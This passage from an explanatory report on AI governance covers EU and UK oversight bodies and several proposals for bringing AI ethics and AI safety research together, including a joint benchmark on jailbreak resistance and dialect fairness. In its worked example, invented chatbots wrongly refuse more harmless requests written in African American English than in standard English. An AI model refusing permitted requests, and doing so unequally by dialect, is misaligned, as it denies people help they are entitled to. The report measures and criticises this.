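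The scientists have the most direct route to action. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a formal alert and ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. In principle, a worrying test result can lead to a legal order within one institution. But these powers cover only general-purpose models, and whether the scientists could use them for discrimination depends on the disputed meaning of "systemic risk" described in the section on the Code of Practice.

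A separate process covers fundamental rights. By November 2024, member states had to list the public bodies that protect these rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. As adopted, the Act let these bodies obtain the documentation that suppliers of high-risk systems must keep. An equality body that received a complaint about the applicant-ranking software, for example, could ask for the supplier's documentation. If that didn't settle the matter, the equality body could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the software. If the fault seemed to lie in a general-purpose model inside the software, the market surveillance authority could ask the AI Office for information about the model.

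On paper, this is the best link between the three fields anywhere, because an ethical complaint leads to a technical test and an authority can act on the result. However, three public bodies may have to cooperate over one rejected applicant before anyone examines the model. Nobody has seriously tried the process, because the duties that would create most of the documents now start only in December 2027.

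None of these bodies has a general power to decide between conflicting safeguards. The Board can issue an opinion, but a data protection authority remains independent, and a court may disagree with both. Legislators produced the clearest settlement so far when they used the Digital Omnibus to ease the conflict between privacy law and testing for bias. That required amending a regulation, which is too slow for most conflicts.

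### Two British approaches

Britain has divided the work more sharply. It founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily and has no power to stop a release.

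A narrow remit lets the institute hire specialists in biology and hacking, and companies know what it wants from them. But it also means that the staff with the closest access to the models are not looking for unequal treatment. A tester who found that a safety filter blocked far more harmless requests in one dialect than in another would have reason to consider the problem outside the institute's remit.

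The UK regulators for competition, data protection and communications set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined a year later. The forum has no powers of its own. During a pilot that began in 2024, it gave informal advice to companies whose questions concerned more than one member. For example, a bank with an AI chatbot could get one answer about financial rules and data protection.

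Its members have also dealt openly with conflicts between safeguards. In 2022 Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the data protection regulator published a joint statement on reconciling online safety with privacy, since checking users' ages or scanning for illegal material can intrude on everyone's privacy. The statement doesn't bind a court, but neither regulator is likely to punish a company that follows it for obeying the other. The approach costs little and would be easy to copy. The main gap is that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not one of the four members.

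### A common home for researchers

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded to bring AI ethics and AI safety research together, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It chooses the papers and reviewers for its conferences, and these choices influence what young researchers think is worth working on, but it cannot compel anyone.

Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of co-authorship to this association, which they praise as a first act of unification. They also point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Separate tracks make it easier to find competent reviewers, but they also allow people to attend the conference and hear only from their own field.

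### Scoring safety and fairness together

Roytburg and Miller's most concrete proposal is a shared benchmark. A model would have to both resist jailbreaking (attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers) and treat groups of people equally by a fairness metric.

Much would depend on how the benchmark was scored. In the example of the two invented chatbots from the section on conflicting safeguards, Version A refused 99% of dangerous requests, but its rate of wrongful refusals was nine percentage points higher for African American English than for standard English. Version B refused 95% of dangerous requests, with a gap of one point. If the benchmark averaged safety and fairness, the company could make up for a large gap by refusing more dangerous requests. If it instead required at least 98% of dangerous requests refused and a gap of no more than two points, both versions would fail, and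 the company would have to look for a third.

Roytburg and Miller don't estimate the cost, but a rough calculation is possible. To detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 3% in standard English to 5% in a dialect, testers would need about 1,500 harmless requests in each variety. This assumes the conventional statistical standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing standard English and five dialects would produce 9,000 answers, which would take 150 hours to read at a minute each. Native speakers would also have to write the requests, and testers would have to replace them as models learned the old ones. The expense would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but it may not be for a public institute in a poor country.

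This proposal has better evidence behind it than the others. The dialect studies described earlier show that a safety score alone can hide unequal treatment, and that measuring the problem can lead to an easy fix. No one has yet shown that a joint score changes which models companies release. Choosing the 98% and two-point figures would again require a value judgement.

### Mixed review panels

Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to create joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both groups. They expect this to make it easier, socially and professionally, for researchers to cross between the fields.

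The proposal would require little money, but it could harm good research. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics may reject a sound paper for being narrow, and one who knows nothing about interview research may dismiss a careful study as anecdote. If co-authorship is compulsory, authors may add a colleague's name just to satisfy the rule. The co-authorship figures don't show that mixed panels would bring the fields closer, or that the resulting papers would make any AI system safer or fairer.

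A conference could test this fairly easily. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often they agreed. The association could do the same with one specialist committee and one mixed committee, then follow the papers they disagreed on.

### Joint work that leaves disagreements standing

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a more modest proposal, which is that the two communities work on problems they share. They don't argue for the other two things that people might mean by bridging the divide (connecting the communities and reconciling their moral and political outlooks) because these may be neither feasible nor desirable. They also don't claim that working on shared problems would resolve even the main tensions.

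In practice, researchers would define a problem together and state where its safety and ethics aspects interact. They might hold workshops where safety and ethics researchers argue against each other, attack the same model together from both points of view, or jointly design evaluations or standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think such work might bring the two communities closer.

Roytburg and Miller suggest ways that AI ethics and AI safety could share methods. Safety researchers have developed interpretability, a set of techniques for examining what happens inside a model, and auditors could use these to look for discrimination. If the applicant-ranking software infers applicants' sex, an audit of its results may miss this when the test CVs don't trigger it, but an examination of the model's inner workings might find it. Ethicists know how to involve affected people in design, which could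 help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow.

The main difficulty here is access. The UN Panel notes that outsiders can use some interpretability methods on closed models only if companies give trusted evaluators deeper access. METR has gained that kind of access for questions about dangerous AI. Auditors who check for discrimination would need similar access, but companies have much less reason to grant it.

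Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 bridging papers, so such work is possible. But the number of papers doesn't show whether it produces better safeguards than two separate teams would.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

In their 2021 paper *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their differences. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement": people with incompatible moral theories can often agree on what to do in a particular case if they don't have to agree on the reasons.

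Compulsory incident reporting is a natural candidate for coordination because safety researchers and ethicists can support the same bill for different reasons. Safety researchers want it because small failures may be early signs of large ones, and ethicists want it because people who were harmed need to know whom to hold responsible. The bill takes little more work to draft than any other, and a legislature would find a coalition of both groups harder to ignore than either group alone.

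The agreement has to cover particulars, though. If the two groups agree only that companies must report "serious incidents", they leave the dispute to whoever defines "serious". California's definition emphasizes death, injury and catastrophe, which gives ethicists almost nothing they want. Sunstein also describes this reverse situation, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk was an agreement of this kind. Legislators could all vote for a text that named both safety and fundamental rights, and the dispute began when thirteen experts had to turn it into a list.

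Stix and Maas argue for their approach, but no one has tested it on a series of AI policies. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is encouraging because people could support it to protect women, to combat child abuse or to require better safeguards. Such agreements are harder to reach when the two groups compete for money or for space in a law. Even if both support a bill on incidents, they may still disagree about whether a funder should pay for an audit of hiring software or a test for biological weapons.
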